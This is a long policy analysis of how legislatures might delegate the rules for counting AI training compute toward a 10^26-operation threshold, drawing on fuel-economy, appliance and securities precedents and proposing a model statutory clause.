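Even a technical correction can be disputed, as one was in 2025. The EPA's test gasoline originally contained no ethanol, but in 2014 the agency decided to switch to a blend with 10 percent ethanol, which holds less energy. To keep the results comparable, it needed a factor for how much a car's mileage falls when the energy in the fuel falls. A factor of 1 means that a 1 percent drop in energy reduces mileage by 1 percent. The EPA had used 0.6 since 1986, and in 2024 it adopted 0.81, based on tests of ten vehicles. Farm and fuel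 groups said the right figure for modern engines was close to 1.

The difference is small. Suppose the new fuel has 2.7 percent less energy, roughly what the challengers' figures imply, and a car's mileage falls by the same percentage, from 40 to 38.9 mpg. The EPA's factor would correct the score only to 39.8 mpg. The same car would score 0.2 mpg lower than before, which would come to $34 per car at the penalty rate of $17 for each tenth of an mpg.

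In *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the comparability clause stops the EPA from changing the standards "through a backdoor." The clause led the Fifth Circuit to look closely at the EPA's factor of 0.81, but the court threw it out on ordinary administrative law grounds, because the EPA had answered pages of detailed criticism in two paragraphs. The court did not decide which factor gives comparable results.

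### The 1/0.15 multiplier for electric cars

The comparability clause governs the EPA's tests but not the Department of Energy's conversion factor for electric cars. Since 1980, the department has had to work out a gasoline-equivalent figure for these cars from considerations listed in the statute, including the vehicle's efficiency, how efficiently the country generates and transmits electricity, the need to conserve energy, the relative scarcity and value of the fuels that power stations use, and how people drive electric cars. Congress told the department to review the figures every year.

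The department's first rule, in 1981, compared the prices of the fuels used to generate electricity with the price of gasoline. In 2000, the department stopped trying to measure scarcity or value and multiplied the energy figure by 1/0.15, or about 6.67. It took this "fuel content factor" from a neighboring section, in which Congress deliberately counts a gallon of liquid alternative fuel as only 0.15 gallons. That section expressly excludes electric cars. The department said it wanted to reward electric cars' benefits to the nation.

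The result was a conversion factor of 82,049 watt-hours per gallon. A worked example in the Federal Register (2026) uses a car that needs 265 watt-hours per mile in the city test and 220 on the highway. With the usual weights, its average is:

0.55 × 265 + 0.45 × 220 = 244.75 watt-hours per mile

Dividing 82,049 by 244.75 gives about 335 mpg. Without the multiplier, the factor set in 2000 would have been about 12,307 watt-hours per gallon, and the same car would have scored 50 mpg.

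CAFE averages reduce the multiplier's effect, because the EPA divides the number of cars by the total fuel they would use if each drove one mile. In a hypothetical fleet of 90 gasoline cars at 30 mpg and 10 of these electric cars, the average is 33.0 mpg with the multiplier and 31.3 without it. To reach 33.0 without it, the manufacturer would have to raise its gasoline cars to about 31.8 mpg. Environmental groups complained that the factor let companies meet the standards while selling less efficient gasoline cars, and in 2021 the department published their petition to change it.

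In 2023, the department proposed to drop the multiplier. It also updated its figures for power stations and the grid, which brought the proposed factor to 23,160. Some commenters said that manufacturers could not adapt so quickly. The final rule of March 2024 therefore kept the full factor through model year 2026 and removed the multiplier in steps from 2027 to 2030. It also measured the grid over the 40 years in which a fleet might still be on the road, which raised the final factor to 28,996. For the car in the example, the changes would have had these effects:

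| Rule | Watt-hours per gallon | Score of the example car |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 rule | 82,049 | 335 mpg |
| 2023 proposal | 23,160 | 95 mpg |
| 2024 rule, model year 2027 | 79,989 | 327 mpg |
| 2024 rule, model year 2028 | 50,427 | 206 mpg |
| 2024 rule, model year 2029 | 36,820 | 150 mpg |
| 2024 rule, model year 2030 onward | 28,996 | 118 mpg |

Thirteen states and the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule because the department had not removed the multiplier at once. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Victory in Fight to Defend Ethanol* (2025) called it an electric-vehicle "handout" that overstated efficiency more than sixfold. To show that the rule harmed them, the states argued that it would raise greenhouse gas emissions and sea levels, and that heavy electric cars would wear out their roads. Legal Planet's *Red States and the American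 Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce are Climate Champions?* (2025), by a former federal official who worked on the factor, noted that it was unusual for these challengers to argue from climate change.

The Eighth Circuit ruled for the states in *Iowa v. Wright* on September 5, 2025, in an opinion by Judge Duane Benton. Benton accepted that the statute gives the department some discretion over how to turn the listed considerations into numbers, but found that the multiplier did not measure the scarcity or value of any fuel. The department had justified it as an incentive to build electric cars, and under that reasoning it could have chosen any multiplier that saved energy overall. Benton also relied on the department's earlier practice of trying to quantify the fuels' values, and on Congress's decision to exclude electric cars from the section containing the 0.15.

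The court was more generous about the rest of the formula, finding that the statute allowed the department to consider the grid over a car's lifetime and to assume that people use electric cars much as they use gasoline cars. But the department broke the rules on public comment by never telling the public that it was considering a 40-year mileage calculation. An agency can therefore lose a measurement choice that its statute allows if it skips a required procedural step.

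The challengers won, but the ruling left them with a larger multiplier than the one they had contested. When a court vacates a rule, the previous one normally returns, and the 2000 rule contains the full 1/0.15 with no end date. The department had warned the court about this. In January 2026 it formally restored the 82,049 figure without inviting comments, saying it had no choice. Iowa sued again on February 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Challenges Amended Electric Vehicle Fuel Economy Rule* (2026). Less is at stake for now because the penalty for missing a CAFE standard has been zero since July 2025.

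### Moving the appliance standard to match the test

Appliance law uses the other kind of comparability clause. The Department of Energy writes both the tests and many of the efficiency standards, so it could tighten or loosen a standard by changing the test. *Test procedures*, section 6293 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the department to review each test at least once every seven years. A test must measure a representative period of use without being unduly burdensome, and the public gets at least 60 days to comment on a change.

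Under subsection (e), which the U.S. Code dates in its present structure to a 1987 act, a change of test takes these steps:

1. The department determines how far the new test would alter measured energy use or efficiency.
2. If the results would change, it uses the new test on a representative sample of products that only just meet the existing standard.
3. The average of those results becomes the new standard.
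4. Models already in use that met the old standard count as meeting the new one. So do later revisions with the same energy characteristics.

Suppose refrigerators of a certain size may use up to 500 kilowatt-hours a year. The figures here are invented. The old test keeps the door shut, and the department adopts a new one that opens it several times a day. Four models that used exactly 500 kilowatt-hours in the old test give these results:

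| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 550 |
| B | 500 | 570 |
| C | 500 | 590 |
| D | 500 | 610 |
| Average | 500 | 580 |

The limit therefore rises from 500 to 580, which keeps the standard about as demanding as before for a typical product. Without the clause, all four models would no longer pass, and the department would have tightened the standard without saying so, by about 14 percent (500/580 ≈ 0.86).

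The new limit is not equally strict for every product. Models C and D use more than 580 kilowatt-hours in the new test and stay legal only because existing models are protected. A new refrigerator with D's consumption would fail, although it would have passed a year earlier. This is sensible if opening the door is part of normal use, because C and D waste more energy in the kitchen than the old test showed. The new limit keeps the average where it was and favors designs that perform well in a more realistic test.

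The two comparability clauses can be mathematically equivalent. If a new test raises every result by 16 percent, an agency can divide the results by 1.16 and keep the limit at 500, which is where the EPA's clause leads, or leave the results alone and raise the limit to 580, which is where the appliance clause leads. The political effects differ because adjusting the results preserves the number the legislature wrote, while adjusting the limit lets everyone see that the measurement has changed.

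The department can still tighten an appliance standard on purpose, because the clause expressly preserves its separate duty to issue new standards, which has its own criteria. A bill described in a report of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would go further and require the department to publish any necessary change to a test before it sets a new standard for the product. When manufacturers comment on the limit, they would then know how the department will measure their products.

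### What the agencies did with their flexibility

These histories give only modest support to the usual argument for delegating measurement, which is that agencies can update it faster than a legislature. The SEC's basic rule on brokers has stood since 1965, although the way people hold shares has changed greatly. The EPA kept its fuel factor at 0.6 for 38 years. The Department of Energy was supposed to review its electric-car factor every year, but it kept its 2000 figure for more than two decades, until a petition prompted a revision. Congress changed the shareholder threshold before the SEC changed how to count shareholders.

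The agencies had reasons for some of these delays. The EPA's test fuel, for example, changed little until 2014. But agencies also put off revisions because they have other work and because those hurt by a revision can sue. The appliance law's seven-year deadline gives an agency a stronger push than permission to revise would, though agencies can neglect deadlines too, as happened with the yearly duty for electric cars.

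| | Shareholders | Passenger-car tests | Electric-car factor | Appliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 500 holders, then 2,000 from 2012 | 22.5 mpg for the tax; CAFE standards | CAFE standards | A limit for each product |
| What the agency decides | Who is a holder of record | How to test a car | How much electricity equals a gallon | How to test a product |
| Limit on the agency | Must serve the public interest or investors, to prevent circumvention | Results comparable with 1975 | Considerations listed in the statute | Must adjust the standard to match |
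| Largest change in a count or score | About 6.9 times in the invented fund example, if the SEC looked through funds | A few percent or less in the fuel dispute | About 6.7 times, from the multiplier | 16 percent in the invented example, offset by the new limit |

The comparability clauses have an advantage over the SEC's clause in dealing with evasion because they do not depend on anyone's motives. In the mileage dispute, manufacturers had done nothing dishonest, since the EPA allowed the older test cars they used, and the correction was still due. The SEC has to show that people chose a form of ownership primarily to avoid the law, so it can do little about an ordinary business practice that has the same effect. But a comparability clause corrects only for changes in the official method. It has no effect when companies change their behavior while the method stays the same, as investors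 did when they moved their shares to brokers.

The number was most stable where Congress told the agency what to preserve. The appliance clause specifies the products to test and the calculation to use, so a court can check the result. The phrase "comparable results" is vaguer. Manufacturers, environmental groups and corn growers have all fought over it, but only over small corrections. The electric-car provision lists considerations but sets no baseline, and the department used it to multiply electric cars' scores by almost seven for a quarter of a century. The EPA's air-permit rule failed in court because it replaced the statutory tonnage. The electric-car multiplier lasted much longer, partly because it looked like one more term in a technical formula.

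None of the three laws exactly matches a statutory compute threshold with delegated counting rules. The Department of Transportation now sets the CAFE standards each year, and the Department of Energy can tighten many appliance standards, so Congress has less control over those numbers than a legislature has over 10^26. Section 12(g) is closer, because Congress wrote the number and a company that crosses it takes on a set of duties. It also has the weakest protection of the three against a change in the counting rules.

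### Why a training run is harder to re-measure

The comparability clauses rely on testing the same object twice. The EPA drove its test vehicles on both fuels to measure how much their mileage fell. The Department of Energy can run the old and new tests on the same refrigerator and measure the difference. The SEC can't repeat an experiment, but a company can list its shareholders again at the end of every year.

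Repeating the hypothetical training run of 9 × 10^25 operations from the first section would occupy 25,000 H100s for about 84 days, and no agency would pay for that to check a counting rule. The agency would instead have to recalculate the old total from the developer's records. This is easy if a new rule adds the arithmetic for attention, because the developer needs only the model's design and the length of its training passages. But if the rule counts discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, and the developer deleted them without recording how many tokens they contained, nobody can recover the exact figure.

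Unlike refrigerator makers, AI developers also have an incentive to keep incomplete records. The department can retest a refrigerator even if the manufacturer throws away the paperwork. But a developer that expects a stricter rule could keep fewer logs and later offer a low estimate of the compute it used. An auditor could not check that estimate against the finished model, because the weights can be used to count its parameters but not the operations that produced them.

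The appliance method also needs a group of similar products near the limit. Thousands of refrigerators may narrowly meet a standard, and a new test will usually change their results by similar amounts. Few models are close to 10^26 operations, and a new counting rule can affect them very differently. Suppose the only two models near the threshold had r values of 0.25 and 7. Their average is about 3.6, so the appliance method would raise the threshold to 3.6 × 10^26. Measured by the old count, the threshold would rise to about 1.45 × 10^27 for models like the first and fall to about 5.2 × 10^25 for models like the second.

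A manufacturer can improve next year's cars, and a company whose shareholders sell out can fall below the SEC's limit and stop reporting, but operations already performed stay in an AI model's total permanently. A new counting rule could therefore bring a finished model under the law, and its developer could not change the model to take it back out. The appliance law's protection for existing products would be easier to transfer to AI than its retesting, because the protection depends only on whether a product complied under the old method on the day before the change.

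## The argument for delegated counting, premise by premise

The case for giving an agency the counting rules, and nothing more, rests on four premises:

1. Counting questions change faster than legislatures amend statutes.
2. An agency can learn the subject and answer those questions better than a legislature can.
3. Developers find it harder to evade rules that an agency can revise than text that stays fixed.
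4. The legislature keeps control of the number.

Speed, expertise and resistance to evasion are reasons to give an agency some power. The reason to limit that power to the counting rules is that the legislature wants to control the threshold itself; otherwise it could delegate the threshold too.

### Counting questions change faster than statutes

A sensible counting rule can quickly go out of date. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that the known scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and that companies fine-tune too often to measure every instance. Within about a year, xAI was reporting reinforcement learning at pre-training scale. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than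 its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If a legislature had written the 2024 advice into statute, its count would now leave out a growing share of training compute.

Heim and Koessler also consider the exact method of measuring a run "not critical," because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a rule that changes a total by a third moves the date a developer's models cross the threshold by only about two and a half months. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly expect most developers to be so far above or below a threshold that they will know whether the law applies.

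This objection holds for small differences but not for large ones. The effect of counting each 4-bit operation as a quarter of an operation equals a full year of growth, and the sevenfold increase from counting a teacher model's training equals about 17 months. The objection also assumes that developers keep scaling up. A company that plans to stay just below 10^26 operations will not cross the threshold a few months later, so the counting rule permanently determines whether it is covered.

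Agencies are not always quicker than legislatures. New York's legislature rewrote its definition of a frontier model about three months after the governor signed the original, while federal rulemaking often takes years. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process by letting an agency put an interim rule into force and take comments afterwards, an option that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends considering. The same article cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year.

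The premise therefore holds if the statute gives the agency a deadline and a fast procedure. Even then, the agency can only improve how the legislature's chosen unit is counted. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

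### What better counting cannot repair

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as much computation as it used for GPT-3, its largest model in 2020. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Any counting rule that treats their training operations alike gives the two models about the same total, however carefully an agency writes it.

Anson Ho uses this comparison in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) to illustrate how better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. His best guess is that the requirement falls about tenfold a year once all training stages are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower estimate for pre-training, based on 231 language models released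 between 2012 and 2023, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The highest recent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

The table converts these rates into the number of operations that would match a 10^26 model two years later.

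| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 language models | 2.7 times (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | 1.4 × 10^25 (2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 10^24 (4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^25) |
| MIRI | About 60 times | About 3 × 10^22 |

These figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. MIRI's rate depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. Ho writes that the error ranges in the published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and that developers often keep their training compute secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training budgets and also found a wide spread, with scores on its capability scale rising by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

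There is also some evidence that the threshold may erode more slowly than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to a few methods that help large training runs more than small ones. According to Ho's summary, replacing an older design with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, developers with small budgets will gain less from new methods than frontier companies will. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying the result near the American threshold requires a lot of extrapolation.

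An agency could offset greater efficiency only by giving each operation more weight every year. At Epoch AI's central rate, an operation would have to count as 10 after one year and as 100 after two. That would in effect change the number in the statute, which the model clause forbids. The agency would also have to decide whether the threshold should fall at all. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast it might need to fall. They think better knowledge of the risks, stronger defenses or a growing burden on small developers could justify leaving it unchanged or raising it.

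*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that continued progress could let developers train catastrophically dangerous models below a threshold, which governments would then have to lower. The paper adds that no threshold would be useful if developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or eventually on a single consumer chip.

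The other limit is that training compute excludes computation at the time of use. A model with 200 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14. If the model makes 100 attempts at a problem, writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning in each and keeps the best, it performs 4 × 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as many, and the answer can be much better. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that enhancements after pre-training, some of which involve no further training, can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

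Computation at the time of use is getting cheaper and more plentiful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that better algorithms account for about a factor of 3. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for total computing capacity. There is still no reliable current figure for how much training compute a developer can replace with computation at the time of use.

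An agency could not sensibly add customers' use to a threshold for training. At 4 × 10^14 operations per answer, a model reaches 10^26 operations after 250 billion answers, so a popular model would become a frontier model just because many people used it. The agency can count computation at the time of use only when the output goes back into training, as synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts do. According to Arnold and Bernardo, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better when computation at the time of use is the same. Training compute therefore helps rank models, even though a fixed figure no longer marks a fixed level of ability.

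### Whether an agency would decide better

Legislators cover many subjects with small staffs, while an agency can specialize. An agency also sees the methods many developers use to count compute, so it can notice a practice that a legislature would hear about only from lobbyists. But it has these advantages only with the people, records and authority to do the work.

Congress would probably look first to the Department of Commerce, which contains two plausible agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the notes to entry 4E091, so it has already drafted American counting rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that in September 2024 the bureau also proposed a rule under the Biden executive order requiring developers to report training above certain thresholds. But the bureau mainly handles export controls, and its notes did not make clear how to treat several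 teacher models or a chain of them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is closer to the technology. In the Third Way think tank memo *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) says that CAISI tests models to inform policymakers and works more closely with some developers on a voluntary basis. Voluntary cooperation is a poor basis for counting operations near a threshold, because the developers with the most to hide can decline. Testing a finished model also takes different skills from auditing a training run, which requires chip logs, token counts and a history of the weights.

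Congress could give the rulemaking power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could have the bureau draft and enforce the rules and CAISI provide technical advice. Congress would also have to add powers that the model clause lacks, so that the agency could demand training records, inspect them and protect trade secrets. The agency would need enough staff to keep up, since Heim and Koessler suggest reconsidering a threshold at least every couple of months.

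States face a harder problem because New York's new office has no track record in counting yet, and California's Department of Technology can only advise. Arnold and Bernardo list weak capacity as one of three main barriers to updating definitions, along with fear of overreach and fear of sudden change.

Much of the expertise in counting compute is in the industry. Heim and Koessler recommend the counting guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading AI developers. An agency could save a lot of work by adopting such guidance, but it would be using rules written by the companies it regulates. It would at least need staff who could recognize when a technical convention lowered the compute totals of the companies that wrote it.

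Politics can also undo an agency's expert work. The Department of Commerce abandoned the 4E091 rule about four months after publishing it, and a new administration could do the same with counting rules. A statute would be harder to reverse. Delegation is still likely to produce better answers on technical details than a legislature would, if Congress pays for the work and the law contains a usable counting method for periods when the agency does nothing.

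### Which kinds of evasion a rule can reach

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute. Some of these are accounting tricks, which a better counting rule can address. Others reduce the computation itself or move it out of training. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, includes both in its concern about gaming. One of its examples is a developer that limits training compute and improves the model by other means. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary technical progress rather than circumvention. Their view fits a counting law better, because a developer that uses fewer operations has complied with it.

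| Practice | Can a counting rule reach it? | What limits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one run among affiliates | Yes, by adding the parts | The agency needs every affiliate's records |
| Calling late pre-training "evaluation" | Yes, by counting all work that changed the weights | Labels in the logs may be false |
| Leaving out the developer's own secret teacher | Yes, if the agency may count it | The teacher may not appear in any public document |
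| Secretly using a rival's model as a teacher | On paper | Neither company has the full record |
| Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations | No | The developer is below the number |
| Using a more efficient method | No | The developer performed fewer operations |
| Letting the model reason longer for each answer | No | The computation is not training |

*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, suggests that some developers might avoid regulation by ending training just below the threshold, and so release models that are more biased or error-prone. A counting rule could not prevent this, because the only remedy would be a different threshold or a different kind of test.

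Even against accounting tricks, a revisable rule has weaknesses. Developers can tell from detailed rules exactly what counts and what doesn't, and they can lobby for an exception at each revision. A short general standard, such as the words "other material modifications" in SB 53, is harder to plan around because nobody knows in advance what a court will include.

A revision also comes too late to stop the first company that uses a trick. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.5 × 10^26, and the agency takes 18 months to close the gap. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would by then be eight times as big. If the developer had kept pace, its latest model would be over the threshold even with the trick. For companies at the frontier, then, this kind of evasion mostly delays coverage. It is more useful to a company that wants to stay near the threshold, and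 the revised rule would catch that company.

The agency has to discover an accounting trick before it can revise its rules to stop it, and a developer that claims to be below the threshold may not have to report anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor computing below the threshold for this reason. A legislature could require records, but no other duties, from anyone who uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That would be a second statutory number, so the legislature should set it openly. Revisable rules would probably resist accounting tricks better than fixed text if the agency had these records, but otherwise it might revise its rules only after a leak.

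### Whether the number stays with the legislature

A counting rule can move the effective threshold, so the figure in the statute does little by itself to limit the agency. In extreme cases, courts can probably stop an agency from rescaling the count, but that limit will become harder to maintain as the statutory figure gets older.

If a legislature set the threshold at 10^26 operations and left it unchanged for three years, a developer could then match the original 10^26 models with about 5 × 10^24 operations, assuming the lowest central rate in the table above, 2.7 times a year. An official who believed that the newer models needed oversight could not change the threshold, and could cover them only through a counting rule that multiplied totals by about 20.

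An agency could also face pressure to count fewer operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Kumar and Manning knew of only two publicly available models above that level in April 2025. An agency with staff for 20 models might be tempted to discount some operations to reduce its workload, much as the EPA raised its permit trigger for greenhouse gases.

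Efficiency and growth therefore weaken the link between the number and what the legislature wanted, and an agency with power over counting may be tempted to use it to compensate. The legislature can reduce that temptation by reviewing the number itself. California's yearly report from the Department of Technology could prompt a review, but legislators can ignore it. The premise is true of a legislature that keeps using its power over the number. If the legislature stops, the law needs firm limits on the counting weights, or the agency will end up choosing the threshold.

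### Two rival designs

A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the whole counting method into the statute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that operations are a good measure of risk, but they accept the need for clear rules and think a test with several qualitative parts would discourage innovation. A statutory method would suit that view. Developers could calculate their totals years ahead, and an agency could not change the counting rules. The method would also have more democratic legitimacy, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists as one of the main advantages of a statutory definition.

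The answers to many counting questions seem likely to last. A chip performs a multiplication whether the inputs have 4 bits or 16, and an idle expert performs none. A legislature could settle each point in a sentence. It would have more trouble with reinforcement learning, synthetic data and models that several companies train in turn, because developers are still changing their methods. Mistakes in a statute would also last longer. The European Commission can reissue its guidelines to correct the footnote that confuses a model's parameters with its width, but a legislature that had enacted the footnote would have to pass another law.

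The other design also delegates the threshold itself. An agency can lower it when training becomes more efficient or raise it when more models turn out to be harmless, which directly addresses the problem that counting rules cannot solve. The new figure is public, so anyone can argue about it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked this way, and the AI Act does.

Critics of this design worry that an agency could greatly extend the law or surprise companies in the middle of their plans. A legislature could reduce the danger by setting a range for the threshold, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and requiring notice before any change. Letting the agency openly move the threshold tenfold within such a range seems less dangerous than giving it unlimited power over the weights used in counting, which could have the same effect without anyone announcing a new threshold.

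A law could also tie the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that would cover every model within a factor of ten of that run. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas a fixed threshold covers more new models each year. But one company's count would then affect whether other companies' models are covered. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover a model trained with 7 × 10^25. If a new counting rule doubled only the largest run's total, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the smaller model would no longer be covered.

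Most published proposals concern the threshold number or the legal definition, and only a few discuss how to count compute. Heim and Koessler want the threshold updated regularly, as do Arnold and Bernardo. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, is more skeptical in her 2024 essay on the limits of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a capability-based definition and keep it current. Her article does not discuss who should write counting rules.

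Cohere addresses counting more directly, asking for industry-wide standards on calculating operations that cover every training stage, low-precision models and mixtures of experts. It also points out that adding up the operations of all the models in a combined system can overstate the risk of any one model, while counting each model separately can understate the risk of the whole system. Cohere draws heavily on Hooker's essay, so the two are not independent, and as a developer it has a stake in the rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* offers the nearest published support for dividing the work between statute and agency. It favors a broad statutory definition with a more technical one that an agency can update, but it discusses definitions in general, not counting rules.

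A legislature that expects to revisit its threshold every year or two has good reason to keep the number in statute and delegate the unsettled counting questions. An adjustable number within fixed limits would probably work better over time if the legislature expects to pass only one law.

### Safeguards for the model clause

A legislature that chose delegated counting could put the lasting answers in the statute and limit what the agency does with the rest. An expanded model clause might read:

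> (a) A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The agency shall determine by rule which operations count toward that number and with what weight, but may not change the number. (b) The agency may use this power only to measure the computation that produced a model or to prevent evasion. It may not use the power to offset changes in what models can do, or to choose which developers the law covers. (c) A 16-bit operation counts as one. Before adopting a rule, the agency shall publish the totals of a representative list of recent models under that rule and under clause (h). If any total differs by more than 25 percent, the rule has no effect until the legislature approves it by law. (d) No operation counts more than once toward the same model's total. (e) All operations that a developer and its affiliates perform to train a model's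 weights count together, however they divide or label the runs. (f) A new rule does not apply to a training run that began before the agency proposed the rule. This exemption lasts one year and covers only operations the developer had planned in writing when the run began. (g) A developer shall report its best single estimate. An error of up to 30 percent made in good faith does not lead to a penalty, but the law covers every model whose true total exceeds the number. (h) Until the agency adopts a different rule, every addition and multiplication counts as one operation if it is part of pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (including discarded attempts) or the generation of unpublished training data. Repeats made only to save memory do not count.

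The purpose limit in (b) protects the legislature's control of the number. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest purpose clauses, but in their examples the regulator's purpose is to target the most advanced or riskiest models. That makes sense for an agency that sets the threshold. An agency that only counts should not ask which models deserve regulation, because it would then be tempted to adjust the weights. The drawback is that the agency must leave a dangerous model alone if an honest count puts it below the threshold.

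The comparability test in (c) supports the same premise, and a court can apply it. It compares every new rule with the original method because small changes can accumulate. Four successive increases of 24 percent would multiply a total by about 2.4. The test also applies to each model separately, since an average could hide a large increase for one model and a large decrease for another. The list of models has to include recent low-precision and sparse models, or the test would miss a rule that affects only those.

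This safeguard slows the agency. A rule that counted the compute used for a developer's own teacher model could multiply some totals by seven, so it would have to go back to the legislature. That is a serious drawback, because secretly using a teacher model is one of the more plausible ways to evade the law. A legislature concerned about this could decide whether to count teacher models when it passed the statute.

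The ban on double counting also helps preserve the threshold the legislature set, since an agency could otherwise inflate a model's total by counting shared training several times. The ban applies to each model separately, so two models built on the same pre-training run would both include that run in their totals. Developers would have to record how each model was derived from earlier ones, which is easy at the time but may be impossible later.

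The anti-splitting rule supports the claim that delegated counting resists evasion. If two affiliates each use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then average the weights, paragraph (e) gives the merged model a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Unlike the SEC's anti-evasion clause, the rule requires no proof of motive, so it will sometimes cover companies that divided their work for ordinary business reasons. The agency would still have to decide by rule how to treat a base model from an unrelated company.

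Developers can more easily accept flexible counting rules if runs already begun stay under the old ones, and their acceptance makes it easier for the agency to revise the rules often. Developers already estimate their compute in advance, so a written plan adds little work. The exemption covers only the operations in that plan, because otherwise a company could start a run with 10^22 operations the day before a rule change is proposed and keep extending it under the old rule. The exemption's drawback is that two companies with identical models could have different duties for up to a year.

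The error margin makes the agency's job easier because it does not have to demand more precision than engineers can provide. If a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations in good faith and an audit finds 1.1 × 10^26, the error is about 22 percent. The developer faces no penalty but must meet the statute's duties from then on. The margin does not protect a company that had a higher estimate in its own files. The public may go without the protections those duties provide for several months, and the agency will sometimes have to prove that an error was not honest.

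The default method applies if the agency never acts, which would otherwise defeat the premise about competence. SB 1047 had a similar provision that kept the original figures in force until the state agency adopted new ones. Here the default has to be complete enough for a developer to use alone. It counts every multiplication, including the attention arithmetic that 6ND omits, so the agency would not need to correct it later.

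A default also affects who wants the agency to act. Developers will prefer delay if the default is lenient, and the agency may never write rules. If it is strict, they will push for a replacement and supply the technical evidence the agency needs. Paragraph (h) is fairly strict because it counts discarded attempts. But some developers would have duties under a crude rule until the agency improved it, and an agency short of money might leave it in place for years.
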